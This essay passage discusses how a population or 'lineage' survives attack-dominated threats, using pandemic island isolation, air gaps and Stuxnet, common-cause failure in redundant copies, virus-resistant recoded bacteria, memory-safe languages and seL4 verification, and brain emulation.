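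COVID-19 was a partial test of isolation. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) cites 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands and 194.3 elsewhere, even though islands had generally scored worse on preparedness. Places that tried to exclude or eliminate the virus had slightly fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while places that did not try had 166.5 excess deaths per 100,000. Many of the successful places were islands, so geography may explain some of the difference.

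Baum and Adams argue that a refuge need not be an island. By January 2022, Western Australia had recorded 49 COVID-19 cases per 100,000 people, compared with 5,590 for Australia as a whole. China shares land borders with 14 countries and was where the virus first spread, yet it also kept reported cases very low through severe restrictions and mass testing. After two people brought the virus across the border from Myanmar, authorities tested more than 280,000 residents.

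Western Australia reopened in March 2022, after most of its people had been vaccinated. China ended its policy that December, and a senior health official estimated that about 80 percent of the population caught the virus within weeks. Isolation was most valuable for gaining time until there was a vaccine. If a domain stayed offense-dominant forever, no such remedy would arrive, and a lineage would have to keep bearing d for as long as the threat lasted.

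Protection against one kind of attack can also increase exposure to another. Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on dangers such as nuclear war, volcanic eruptions, cyberattacks and pandemics, and found no place resilient to all of them. Australia did best, but even it would need continued trade and cooperation. A remote island may escape a disease and then run out of fuel or medicine. A large industrial base helps a country replace lost imports, but modern digital controls give attackers more to disrupt. When Russian cyberattacks disabled parts of Ukraine's electricity grid, operators could restore power by hand, which is harder with newer equipment.

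### Physical gaps between computers

Computer engineers try to isolate important machines with an air gap, meaning that no network connects them to the outside. The Iranian enrichment plant that Stuxnet attacked had an air gap, but engineers, software and spare parts still had to come in. The attackers appear to have infected the computers of outside contractors, and the worm then entered the plant on USB drives or other equipment that people carried in.

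The gap still made the attack much harder. The attackers couldn't count on sending commands to the worm once it was inside, so they had to build in its instructions, including how to recognise the right equipment. This took detailed knowledge of the plant and probably years of work by two states. Stuxnet damaged perhaps 1,000 of about 9,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It also spread to roughly 100,000 non-target computers, most of them in Iran.

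An air gap limits what an attacker can gain as well as its chance of success. To steal secrets or keep control of a machine, an attacker needs a way to get information out, but to destroy the machine it only needs a way in. An attacker that can only cross the gap inward may therefore be able to destroy a machine but not capture it, and in a large population destruction usually brings the attacker little. But an isolated computer may also miss patches that connected ones receive, so it can remain vulnerable to an attack that no longer works elsewhere.

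### Distance in space

A settlement on another planet would face the same difficulty as the enrichment plant if it needed supplies from home. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, models a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1 percent a year. The settlement needs about 1.8 tonnes of new and replacement equipment per resident every year. Making this equipment locally instead of importing it would raise average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts.

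Stockpiles can sustain such a settlement for a while without imports, but it fails when the first indispensable item runs out. A settlement with food for ten years and spare air valves for six months is secure for only six months. Turyshev considers Earth-supported settlements credible, but says that nobody can yet say when fully independent ones will exist. Until a settlement is fully independent, the loss of Earth would eventually destroy it too.

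For independent settlements, the main argument that distance favours defense is that far-off targets can dodge. To destroy something distant, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a small area. Suppose it fires a laser from one light-hour away at a ship 200 metres across. The attacker sees where the ship was an hour ago, and the beam takes another hour to arrive. If the ship can accelerate at a thousandth of Earth's gravity in a direction the attacker can't predict, it could be anywhere within about 250 kilometres of its expected position. To be sure of hitting it, the beam would have to cover more than six million times the ship's area. At twice the distance, the beam would have to cover an area 16 times larger.

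Large structures benefit much less. A mirror 10,000 kilometres across with the same acceleration would also move about 250 kilometres in two hours, so a beam aimed at its centre would still hit it. It could escape only if the attacker were more than about four light-hours away, roughly the distance from the Sun to Neptune. A thin mirror of that size might also tear under that acceleration. If its owners had to replace it with smaller, less productive collectors, the lost output would be another form of d.

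Dodging also doesn't work against a missile that can steer. A defender may see a slow missile coming and have years to prepare, but a missile moving at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after the first sign of its launch. But such a fast missile would be hard to turn sharply, so whether a target could dodge it depends on engineering that nobody has done yet.

Over a much longer time, distance may provide absolute protection. Assadi, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, notes that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut galaxy groups off from one another. No attack launched after that point could reach another group, because not even light could. But gravity will hold each group together, so galaxies in the same group, such as the Milky Way and Andromeda, will remain within reach of each other.

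None of this would stop an attack that spreads by itself at nearly the speed of light, such as vacuum decay, from destroying everything within its reach. Dodging wouldn't help, because the attack wouldn't need to be aimed. A laser beam weakens as it spreads out, but vacuum decay would release new energy wherever it went, so distance wouldn't weaken it. The expansion of the universe would protect only places that were already too far away for the decay to ever reach when it began.

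*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that threats to a species shrink as it spreads. Settling a nearby star removes the danger of extinction in a war between planets, and a civilisation can destroy itself completely only while it can destroy all its colonies. Stone concludes nearly the opposite, because each new settlement is another place where a galactic disaster might begin.

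Both arguments can be right, since they concern different disasters. Suppose each settlement has a 10 percent chance per century of a local disaster that destroys only itself, and a 0.01 percent chance of starting one that destroys every settlement. If all these events are independent, one settlement has about a 10 percent chance of extinction in the first century. With four or five settlements the risk falls to about 0.05 percent, but each further settlement raises it, to 1 percent with 100 settlements and 63 percent with 10,000.

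### When copies fail together

If a lineage has n copies and each has an independent chance q of being lost, the chance of losing all of them is qⁿ. With five copies and a 10 percent risk for each, that chance is one in 100,000. This assumes that whatever destroys one copy has no effect on the others.

Copies often share a flaw, a supplier or a route of attack. The loss of several at once for such a reason is a common-cause failure. If a share b of each copy's risk comes from causes that destroy every copy, the chance of losing them all is roughly

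bq + ((1 − b)q)ⁿ.

Reliability engineers use this kind of model for backup equipment such as pumps and generators. The table gives the results when q is 10 percent.

| Copies | No common causes | b = 1% | b = 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

With b at 10 percent, five copies have about a 1 percent chance of all being lost, 1,000 times the risk without common causes. Doubling the number of copies hardly changes this, whereas halving b cuts it to about 0.5 percent. After the second or third copy, the lineage would gain more from separating its copies further than from adding more.

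The difference that common causes make grows over time. A lineage can replace a single lost copy, but it has nothing to rebuild from if it loses all its copies together. If it replaces its losses each century, a 1 percent risk per century of losing every copy becomes 63 percent over 100 centuries. Without common causes, the risk over the same period would be about 0.1 percent. Replacing a copy also requires some contact between the survivors and the empty site, and an attack might use the same route.

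Estimates of b from accidents may be too low for attacks, because an accident affects every copy only if something happens to connect them, but an attacker can search for such a connection.

### Different programs with the same mistakes

Building each copy differently can reduce b. Software engineers hoped that if separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the programs would rarely fail at the same time. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately from one specification, wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

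Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed together. Some students had made the same mistake in a difficult part of the geometry, while others had made different mistakes that affected the same unusual inputs.

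Writing separate versions still helped. Judging by the failure counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have been wrong about 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, it would have been wrong roughly 650 times less often. Professional teams might have made fewer mistakes in common than students did. But the inputs were random, and an attacker would look for the two inputs that made eight versions fail at once.

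Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five other security specialists applied this concern to the whole economy in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). Microsoft's operating systems ran on more than 90 percent of personal computers, so one flaw could expose nearly all of them, much as one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. The specialists recommended that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government. The trade association that published the paper represented some of Microsoft's competitors, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes the dominant system.

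Variety makes complete failure rarer without necessarily lowering the average loss. Suppose any operating system has a 10 percent chance per year of a flaw that disables every computer running it. If everyone uses the same system, the chance of losing everything is 10 percent. If half use one system and half use another, and their flaws are independent, the chance of losing everything falls to 1 percent, but the chance of losing half is 18 percent. The average loss is 10 percent either way. In a weakest-link structure, where losing either half means losing everything, adding a second system raises the risk from 10 to 19 percent.

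The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 was a common-cause failure without an attacker. CrowdStrike, which sells software for detecting intrusions, sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows machines, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations.

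The affected machines were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, but many were in organisations that other people depended on. Apple and Linux computers with CrowdStrike's software were unaffected, so an organisation that used several operating systems could keep some of its computers running. The outage shows how protecting every copy with the same defense can raise b. Security software needs deep access to a computer, and one mistake in it can disable every machine it protects.

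### Copies that drift apart

Making copies more different may eventually turn them into separate lineages. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) acknowledges that a population in many separate habitats has redundancy, but argues that groups that leave for other stars would diverge in ideology and technology and might eventually come into conflict. It argues that this danger is greater than the astronomical threats they would escape by leaving. A settlement that no longer shares its founders' aims doesn't preserve their lineage, even if it survives, and it may become an enemy that already has their location.

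Forethought describes the opposite approach, in which an AI system enforces a constitution indefinitely. The founders would store copies of the system in several places and periodically reload the original to check whether later versions still had the same goals. This would protect the system against fires, missiles and drift in its goals. But identical copies have identical flaws, so b could be close to one for an attack that exploits one of them. A lineage might reduce the problem by giving its copies the same aims but different programs, though the experiment with 27 versions suggests that the programs would still share some flaws.

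### Keeping a share against faster rivals

A lineage that survives in isolation may still lose nearly all its share of resources. Suppose two lineages start with half each. The connected one grows by 2 percent per period, and the isolated one by 1.5 percent. The isolated lineage has 38 percent of the total after 100 periods but only 8 percent after 500. If one disaster during those 500 periods destroys 90 percent of what the connected lineage holds and leaves the isolated one unharmed, the isolated lineage ends with 46 percent. It ends with the larger share only if the disaster destroys more than about 91 percent.

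The timing of isolation therefore matters. While some stars are unclaimed, an isolated lineage's slower growth lets rivals reach more of them first, and the lineage may never gain them. Once every star has an owner, isolation reduces what the lineage produces but need not reduce its territory. A lineage that stays connected during the expansion and separates afterwards loses much less, provided it survives being exposed while connected.

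Dormant copies take far fewer resources than isolated settlements. A hidden archive might hold everything needed to restart a lineage while using a millionth of the lineage's resources. If an attack destroyed the rest, the lineage would survive with almost nothing. Even if it then grew as fast as its rivals, its share would stay tiny. It could recover only if there were unclaimed resources or if its rivals had been destroyed too. Even then, growing a million-fold at 2 percent per period would take about 700 periods.

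Aggressors can use the same methods. In the earlier disease example, an attacker whose weapon had an 80 percent chance of coming back to it lost 26 percent of its resources on average. If it first closed its borders and reduced that chance to 20 percent, it would gain 4 percent on average, not counting the cost of the closure. An isolated reserve population would also make it less afraid of its own weapon. However, closing its borders before any outbreak might make its neighbours suspicious, and they could then close theirs.

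## Replacing the vulnerable substrate

A lineage that can't secure or hide its substrate may be able to replace it. A substrate is the material or system a lineage runs on, such as cells, a programming language or computer hardware. Changing it can make a whole kind of attack impossible. Smallpox can't infect a computer, for example. Engineers have tried changing the substrate of bacteria and software, but nobody has yet moved a mind to a new one.

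### Cells that viruses can't read

A virus carries genes but lacks most of the machinery for turning them into proteins, so it uses the machinery of the cell it infects. This works because almost all life shares one genetic code. As the US Department of Energy's *Creating a Virus-Resistant Bacterium Using a Synthetic Engineered Genome* explains, the four letters of DNA form 64 three-letter words, called codons. Molecules called transfer RNAs, or tRNAs, read the codons and add the matching amino acids to a growing protein. There are only 20 amino acids, so several codons can stand for the same one. Six codons stand for serine, for example.

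This redundancy lets engineers remove a codon from a genome by replacing every copy with another codon that has the same effect. In 2019, a team at Britain's Medical Research Council did this with the bacterium E. coli. According to Zimmer (2025) in The New York Times, such a project requires building the whole genome from scratch, because the genome is about four million letters long and each codon appears in thousands of places. The new strain, Syn61, survived without two of the serine codons and one codon that marks the end of a protein.

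Robertson, Funke and colleagues (2021), in *Sense Codon Reassignment Enables Viral Resistance and Encoded Polymer Synthesis*, then deleted the molecules that read those three codons. The bacterium no longer needed these molecules, but viruses did, because the cell stalled whenever it reached one of the codons in a viral gene. As a result, the strain resisted a broad range of viruses.

But some viruses bring their own tRNAs. In *A swapped genetic code prevents viral infections and gene transfer*, Nyerges, Vinke and colleagues (2023) first tried to infect the strain with 11 known viruses that carry a tRNA for the missing serine codons, but none succeeded. They then exposed it to 13 samples of wastewater and other material from Massachusetts, and five contained viruses that killed it. They isolated 12 new viruses, each with between 10 and 27 tRNA genes. One of the most aggressive needed only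 an hour to multiply in a cell. Earlier tests had made the strain look safer than it was because they hadn't included viruses like these.

Nyerges and colleagues responded by engineering a strain that reads the two serine codons as leucine, an amino acid with very different chemical properties. A virus can still bring a tRNA that reads them as serine, but that tRNA has to compete with the cell's own, so many viral proteins contain the wrong amino acid. The first version used altered tRNAs from E. coli, and the viruses still multiplied to about ten million per millilitre. A second version used altered tRNAs from viruses and blocked all 12. The researchers then searched sewage and other samples and found no virus that could infect it, but they can't rule out that one exists, and they didn't give viruses a long time to evolve.

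The protection slowed the bacterium's growth. Its population doubled every 69 minutes, compared with 44 minutes for the strain it came from. If equal numbers of the two grew without limit for a day, the faster strain would outnumber the slower one by about 3,400 to one. Viruses would have to destroy more than 99.97 percent of the faster strain for the slower one to outnumber it. Bacteria outside a laboratory rarely grow so fast, and further work may narrow the gap in growth rates.

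### Keeping the protection during peace

A population can lose this protection if nothing attacks it for a while. In *Genetic Code-Locking Confers Stable Virus Resistance to a Recoded Organism*, Zürcher, Dickson and colleagues (2025) grew bacteria with reassigned codons in conditions where they didn't need their new tRNAs. More and more cells lost the tRNAs, and after about three days viruses could infect the population again. Retaliators in the animal contests had the same problem, because those that stopped being ready to fight back did as well as the others until an aggressor appeared.

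Zürcher and colleagues solved this by using the new code to write a gene that the bacteria needed to survive. Cells that lost the new tRNAs then died, so the population stayed resistant. They call this code-locking. Because the organism needs the defense to stay alive, selection preserves it even when there is nothing to defend against.

Viruses might still adapt. One virus that infects a yeast with an unusual genetic code has lost all but one copy of the codon that the yeast reads differently. The viruses that Zürcher and colleagues studied have more than 1,000 affected codons, so they would need a great many changes at once. They might instead evolve a way to destroy the cell's altered tRNAs.

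More radical changes to the genetic code should make it harder for viruses to adapt. In 2025 the British team announced Syn57, which uses only 57 of the 64 codons (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life*). It grows more slowly than ordinary E. coli, according to ZME Science. The Harvard group behind the leucine swap has been working on its own 57-codon strain, and the US government's Genomic Science Program reports that the group has already identified viruses whose tRNAs might overcome that strain's resistance.

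Recoding the human genome would be much harder. It is more than 700 times as long as that of E. coli, and a living adult has trillions of cells. In 2022, *Multiplex base editing to convert TAG into TAA codons* proposed replacing one stop codon throughout the genome of human cells to make them resistant to viruses, and noted that nobody had yet reported recoding the human genome. Work on cells more complex than bacteria has begun in other organisms. Mordaka, Clouston and colleagues (2026), in *Chlamydomonas chloroplast genes tolerate compression of the genetic code*, removed 13 codons from several genes in an alga's chloroplast, the part of the cell that carries out photosynthesis. The algae survived, but those genes made up only about 20 percent of the chloroplast's protein-coding DNA.

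Even a fully recoded person would be safe only from pathogens, such as viruses, that need human cells to read their genes. Bacteria and fungi have their own machinery for reading genes, so anthrax and mirror bacteria would be as dangerous as before. Recoding also wouldn't protect against poisons, which work without genes.

A new code also creates new risks. Nyerges and colleagues wrote small rings of DNA in their swapped code, and these worked in the new strain but not in ordinary bacteria. So a designer who knew the code might be able to write a virus for it, whereas a natural virus would have to evolve the ability to infect cells that use it. A lineage could give its members different codes so that no single virus could infect them all. Zürcher and colleagues count 60 possible codes for their strain alone, though many of them work poorly. But people with different codes probably could not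 have children together, which might help split one lineage into several.

Another risk is that bacteria protected from viruses might outcompete natural ones. To guard against this, Nyerges and colleagues made a version that needs an artificial amino acid to live. About three cells in a million survived without it. An attacker could presumably kill the rest by cutting off the supply.

### Programs with fewer ways to fail

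The most successful replacement in software so far has been the move from C and C++ to newer languages such as Rust. Programs written in C and C++ can read or write parts of a computer's memory that they shouldn't, and attackers have long used these mistakes to take control of machines. The newer languages prevent most of these mistakes by checking the code before it runs.

Google has been writing more and more of Android, its phone operating system, in these languages. Memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025). Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 percent over six years (The Hacker News, 2024), and Vander Stoep (2025), a Google engineer, writes in *Rust in Android* that it fell below 20 percent in 2025.

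If the counts and percentages cover the same flaws, other kinds of flaw rose from about 70 in 2019 to perhaps 150 in 2024. People may have looked harder for them, but changing the language clearly didn't remove them, since Rust doesn't prevent mistakes such as forgetting to require a password.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. In about five million lines of Rust, Google has found one such flaw, which it fixed before release. The Rust rate is therefore about 0.2 per million lines, or 5,000 times lower. An estimate based on one flaw is very uncertain, and people have had less time to search the Rust code because it is newer. But even if the true rate were five times as high, it would be a thousandth of the C and C++ rate.

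Also, an attack using the one flaw would only have caused a crash on phones with Android's usual memory protections. Engineers still need these protections because about 4 percent of the Rust code is in sections where the programmer has switched off some of the checks, and a great deal of C and C++ remains.

Android's developers, unlike the recoded bacteria, seem to have become faster with the switch to Rust. Rust changes spent about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google compared changes of similar size by overlapping groups of developers, though it did not assign the languages at random. If the result holds more widely, a lineage can close this part of the domain without falling behind its rivals, and selection will favour the safer language even when attacks are rare.

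### What a proof leaves out

A mathematical proof can rule out more mistakes than a safer language can. An operating system's kernel has full control over the machine, so a single mistake in it can undo every other protection. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that a small kernel called seL4 always does exactly what its specification requires. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* later extended the proof to the code the processor runs and to some security properties. For example, in the versions this covers, one program can't alter another's data without permission.

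According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that developed seL4, the proof ran to 200,000 lines for 7,500 lines of code, or about 27 lines of proof per line of code. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design and the invention of new tools. At that rate, Android's five million lines of Rust would take nearly 17,000 person-years. Later projects can reuse the tools, but each line of a larger program may also be harder to prove correct.

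A lineage may not need to prove all of its software correct. If a proven kernel keeps programs apart, a flaw in a video player doesn't have to endanger the program that controls the air supply. The kernel is like the point that both of the intruder's routes passed through, where one good barrier can block both.

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a case in which its verified code, now about 10,000 lines, departed from its specification. But over the same period its developers found small defects in every kind of code and equipment that the proof assumes to be correct, including the hardware, the compiler and the code that starts the machine.

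Hardware is the hardest of these to repair. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of flaws in how modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next. The guesses leave traces that one program can use to work out another's secrets, even if neither program contains a mistake. In some memory chips, reading one row repeatedly can change the contents of the next. A proof that assumes correct hardware doesn't rule out such attacks, and updates can't always fix the flaws behind them. A specification can also be wrong, and a program proven to meet it will then do the wrong thing.

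Better code pushes attackers towards hardware and people, as Böhme and Moore's model would predict. Attacking these targets may take more resources, because anyone with a network connection can reach software flaws, while tampering with a chip usually requires access to a factory or a shipment.

### Minds without bodies

The most complete way to escape disease would be to live without a biological body. A whole brain emulation is a hypothetical computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Saad (2025) describes progress towards such models as modest and writes that they may not be feasible for decades. Other digital minds might come sooner, but emulations matter most here because they might let existing people give up their biological bodies.

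An emulation would be safe from every pathogen, could live where the air was poisonous, and could make backups. But it would face all the dangers of software, including attackers who could copy or alter the emulation itself.

Anders Sandberg and the computer scientist Peter Eckersley examined this trade in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014). They argue that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. If owners can keep control of their computers, emulation looks comparatively safe. If processing power is easy to steal, emulation could upset the balance between states, because whoever stole the computers could run their own workers or soldiers on them.

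Whether computers can be secured also affects whether researchers should publish their methods. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if they can be, but more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour the first view. The seL4 record gives it some support, but the successful attacks on Britain's hardest simulated network show how far ordinary systems are from that standard.

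The economist Robin Hanson describes a society of emulations in *The Age of Em* (2016). An employer could copy a skilled worker for little more than the price of a computer to run it on, so wages would fall until they barely covered that price. Hanson expects most emulations to be copies of a small number of unusually productive people. He also expects them to worry about the theft of minds, since a thief with enough private computers could put a stolen copy to work.

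In a population descended from so few people, a trick that worked on one emulation would probably work on millions. A thief could also practise on a stolen copy, restarting it after every failure until some lie or threat succeeded, and then use the same words on the original. Fraudsters have never been able to do this with human victims. Memory-safe code and a proven kernel would not prevent these attacks, because the emulation would be doing exactly what its software allowed.

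Exchanging one domain for another can therefore make aggression more profitable even if attacks become rarer. In the earlier examples, a successful pathogen left empty land that added 30 percent to the attacker's resources, whereas capturing a digital agent as rich as the attacker doubled them.

### Power, chips and repair

Digital minds would still need physical infrastructure. A human brain runs on about 20 watts from food and repairs much of its own wear, but a computer needs a steady supply of electricity, cooling and spare parts. Making those parts takes mines, chemical plants and some of the world's most complicated factories. Every maker of the most advanced chips currently depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML.

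An attacker that could not infect anybody might therefore destroy power stations or a few chip factories instead. Without electricity, the minds would stop at once, though unlike a human body they might resume unharmed when it returned. Without new chips, they could keep running for years while their machines gradually failed.

All the digital minds in a region might depend on the same grid and factories, so they could fail together even if their software differed. Biological people depend on the grid too, but a village with a well and some fields can manage without chips. A lineage that kept some members of each kind would have fewer shared causes of failure than one that became entirely digital, provided each kind could live without the other.

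### Who is willing to leave?

A lineage may be able to leave biology and still refuse. Some people believe a digital copy would be somebody else, or wouldn't be conscious. Others may accept that the copy is a real person but value pregnancy, food or the living world too much to give them up.

Paul Christiano's *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019) lists human fragility among the reasons a group might be unable to match its rivals' methods. People who want a good future often don't yet know exactly what they want, so somebody has to stay alive and able to think in order to decide. An agent with simple, settled aims can leave everything to machines and doesn't depend on any particular body surviving.

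Even natural disasters would then favour some values over others. Suppose lineages that insist on living bodies hold 90 percent of all resources and digital lineages hold the rest. Every few centuries, a new disease destroys a fifth of what the biological lineages hold and leaves the digital ones unharmed. If everything else is equal, the digital lineages hold just over half of all resources after ten such diseases. They gain this share without attacking anyone, and the biological lineages may have been the more peaceful of the two.

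This would be an evolutionary future in Assadi's sense if almost nobody had wanted it beforehand. The usual remedy, defense against aggressors, would not stop a migration. Carlsmith worries more broadly that good values, such as concern for consciousness, beauty or the prevention of suffering, may be inherently uncompetitive. Here the uncompetitive values would be those that commit their holders to staying biological.

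Selection could continue after the move. In Hanson's society, employers make the most copies of people who work hard and don't mind being copied. People who can't bear the idea of being copied would be rare within a few generations of copying, even if they had been common among the first people scanned.

The effect on values might be smaller than these examples suggest, because most of what people care about doesn't depend on cells. An emulation could presumably love its friends and write music. People who refused might also change their minds after seeing others upload safely. In that case the move would remove an attachment to biology and leave most other values as they were. But if digital minds turned out not to be conscious, nearly everything of value would be lost, even though the copies might still say that nothing had changed.

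### Protecting bodies instead

Those who want to keep their bodies could protect them instead of replacing them. A civilisation that owned many star systems could house ten billion people in sealed habitats with filtered air and use only a tiny part of its resources. How this affects its share depends on whether the resources needed for protection stay fixed or grow with the civilisation.

Suppose a biological lineage and a digital rival start with equal resources. The rival grows by 2 percent per period, and the biological lineage would too if it didn't have to spend resources on protection. The table shows the biological lineage's share of their combined resources.

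| Cost of protection per period | After 100 periods | After 500 periods |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed at 0.1% of starting resources | 49% | 49% |
| Fixed at 1% of starting resources | 36% | 33% |
| Fixed at 1.9% of starting resources | 15% | 5% |
| Always 1% of current resources | 27% | 0.7% |

With a fixed cost, the lineage suffers most of the damage early and then keeps pace with its rival. In the second row, its share never falls below a third. If the cost always takes the same fraction of the lineage's resources, its share shrinks towards zero, as the slower lineage's did in the first example of unequal growth. A fixed cost of 2 percent or more of starting resources would also drive its share towards zero, because it would use up all the lineage's growth from the start.

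The cost might stay fixed if the number of people did and the threats were natural. It would grow if the lineage wanted to settle living people around every star it reached, or if richer attackers could build worse weapons and each improvement called for a matching defense. The argument that great wealth can cover the cost is therefore strongest for accidents and ordinary diseases, and weakest for a domain that stays offense-dominant while attackers get richer too. An agent that cares about ten billion fragile people can also be blackmailed with threats to them, whereas a rival that cares only about its machines can't be threatened this way.

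A lineage could give up much less by keeping its people biological and letting machines run its factories and guard its territory. A disease that killed everyone would then not leave the land empty. In the earlier example, an immune attacker gained 14 percent on average from releasing a disease, but only because it could settle the land afterwards. If machines held the land, the attacker would lose the 1 percent it had used on the attack. The machines could also retaliate. However, they would have to keep acting on behalf of people who might be dead, and anyone who took control of them could take the land.

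Backups are another partial solution. A lineage might store genomes and embryos, or brain scans, and rebuild its people once the danger had passed. Shulman's settlers similarly carry only instructions for the happy lives they want to create. A stored scan needs no network connection, so it would be harder for attackers to reach than a running mind. But thieves who reached it could run it. Encryption would help, although the lineage would lose the backup if it lost the key.

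Backups suit people who want human beings to exist in the distant future. They offer less to someone who wants to go on living and doesn't regard a restored copy as the same person. Selection would still work against this wish for personal survival, but the wish for a future with people in it could survive with little disadvantage.

### The exposed period

Changing substrate takes time, and a lineage may be weaker during the change than before or after it. Android is still partway through such a change. Google mostly writes new code in safer languages and leaves the old code in place, so a phone contains both. A human population that adopted a new genetic code would probably do it through its children, so it would have vulnerable members for at least another lifetime.

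The danger depends on whether the old and new parts can survive without each other. Suppose diseases have a 1 percent chance per year of destroying a lineage's biological half, computer attacks have the same chance of destroying its digital half, and the move from biological to digital takes 30 years. If the lineage needs both halves to survive, it has about a 45 percent chance of being lost during the move, compared with 26 percent if it had stayed entirely biological. If each half can survive alone and rebuild the other within a year, the chance of losing both is about 0.3 percent.

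The first digital minds would almost certainly depend on people to build their chips and repair their power lines, so a plague that killed those technicians would eventually stop the computers too. People who become digital would be much safer if that work were automated first.

The move to digital minds would also make the people who stay biological less safe. Once the digital minds no longer need any biological people, a disease can't harm them, so they lose one of the reasons that biological enemies have for not using biological weapons. Rivals who rely on such weapons become less able to threaten their neighbour as it becomes digital. If they mean to attack at all, they have reason to do it before the move is complete.
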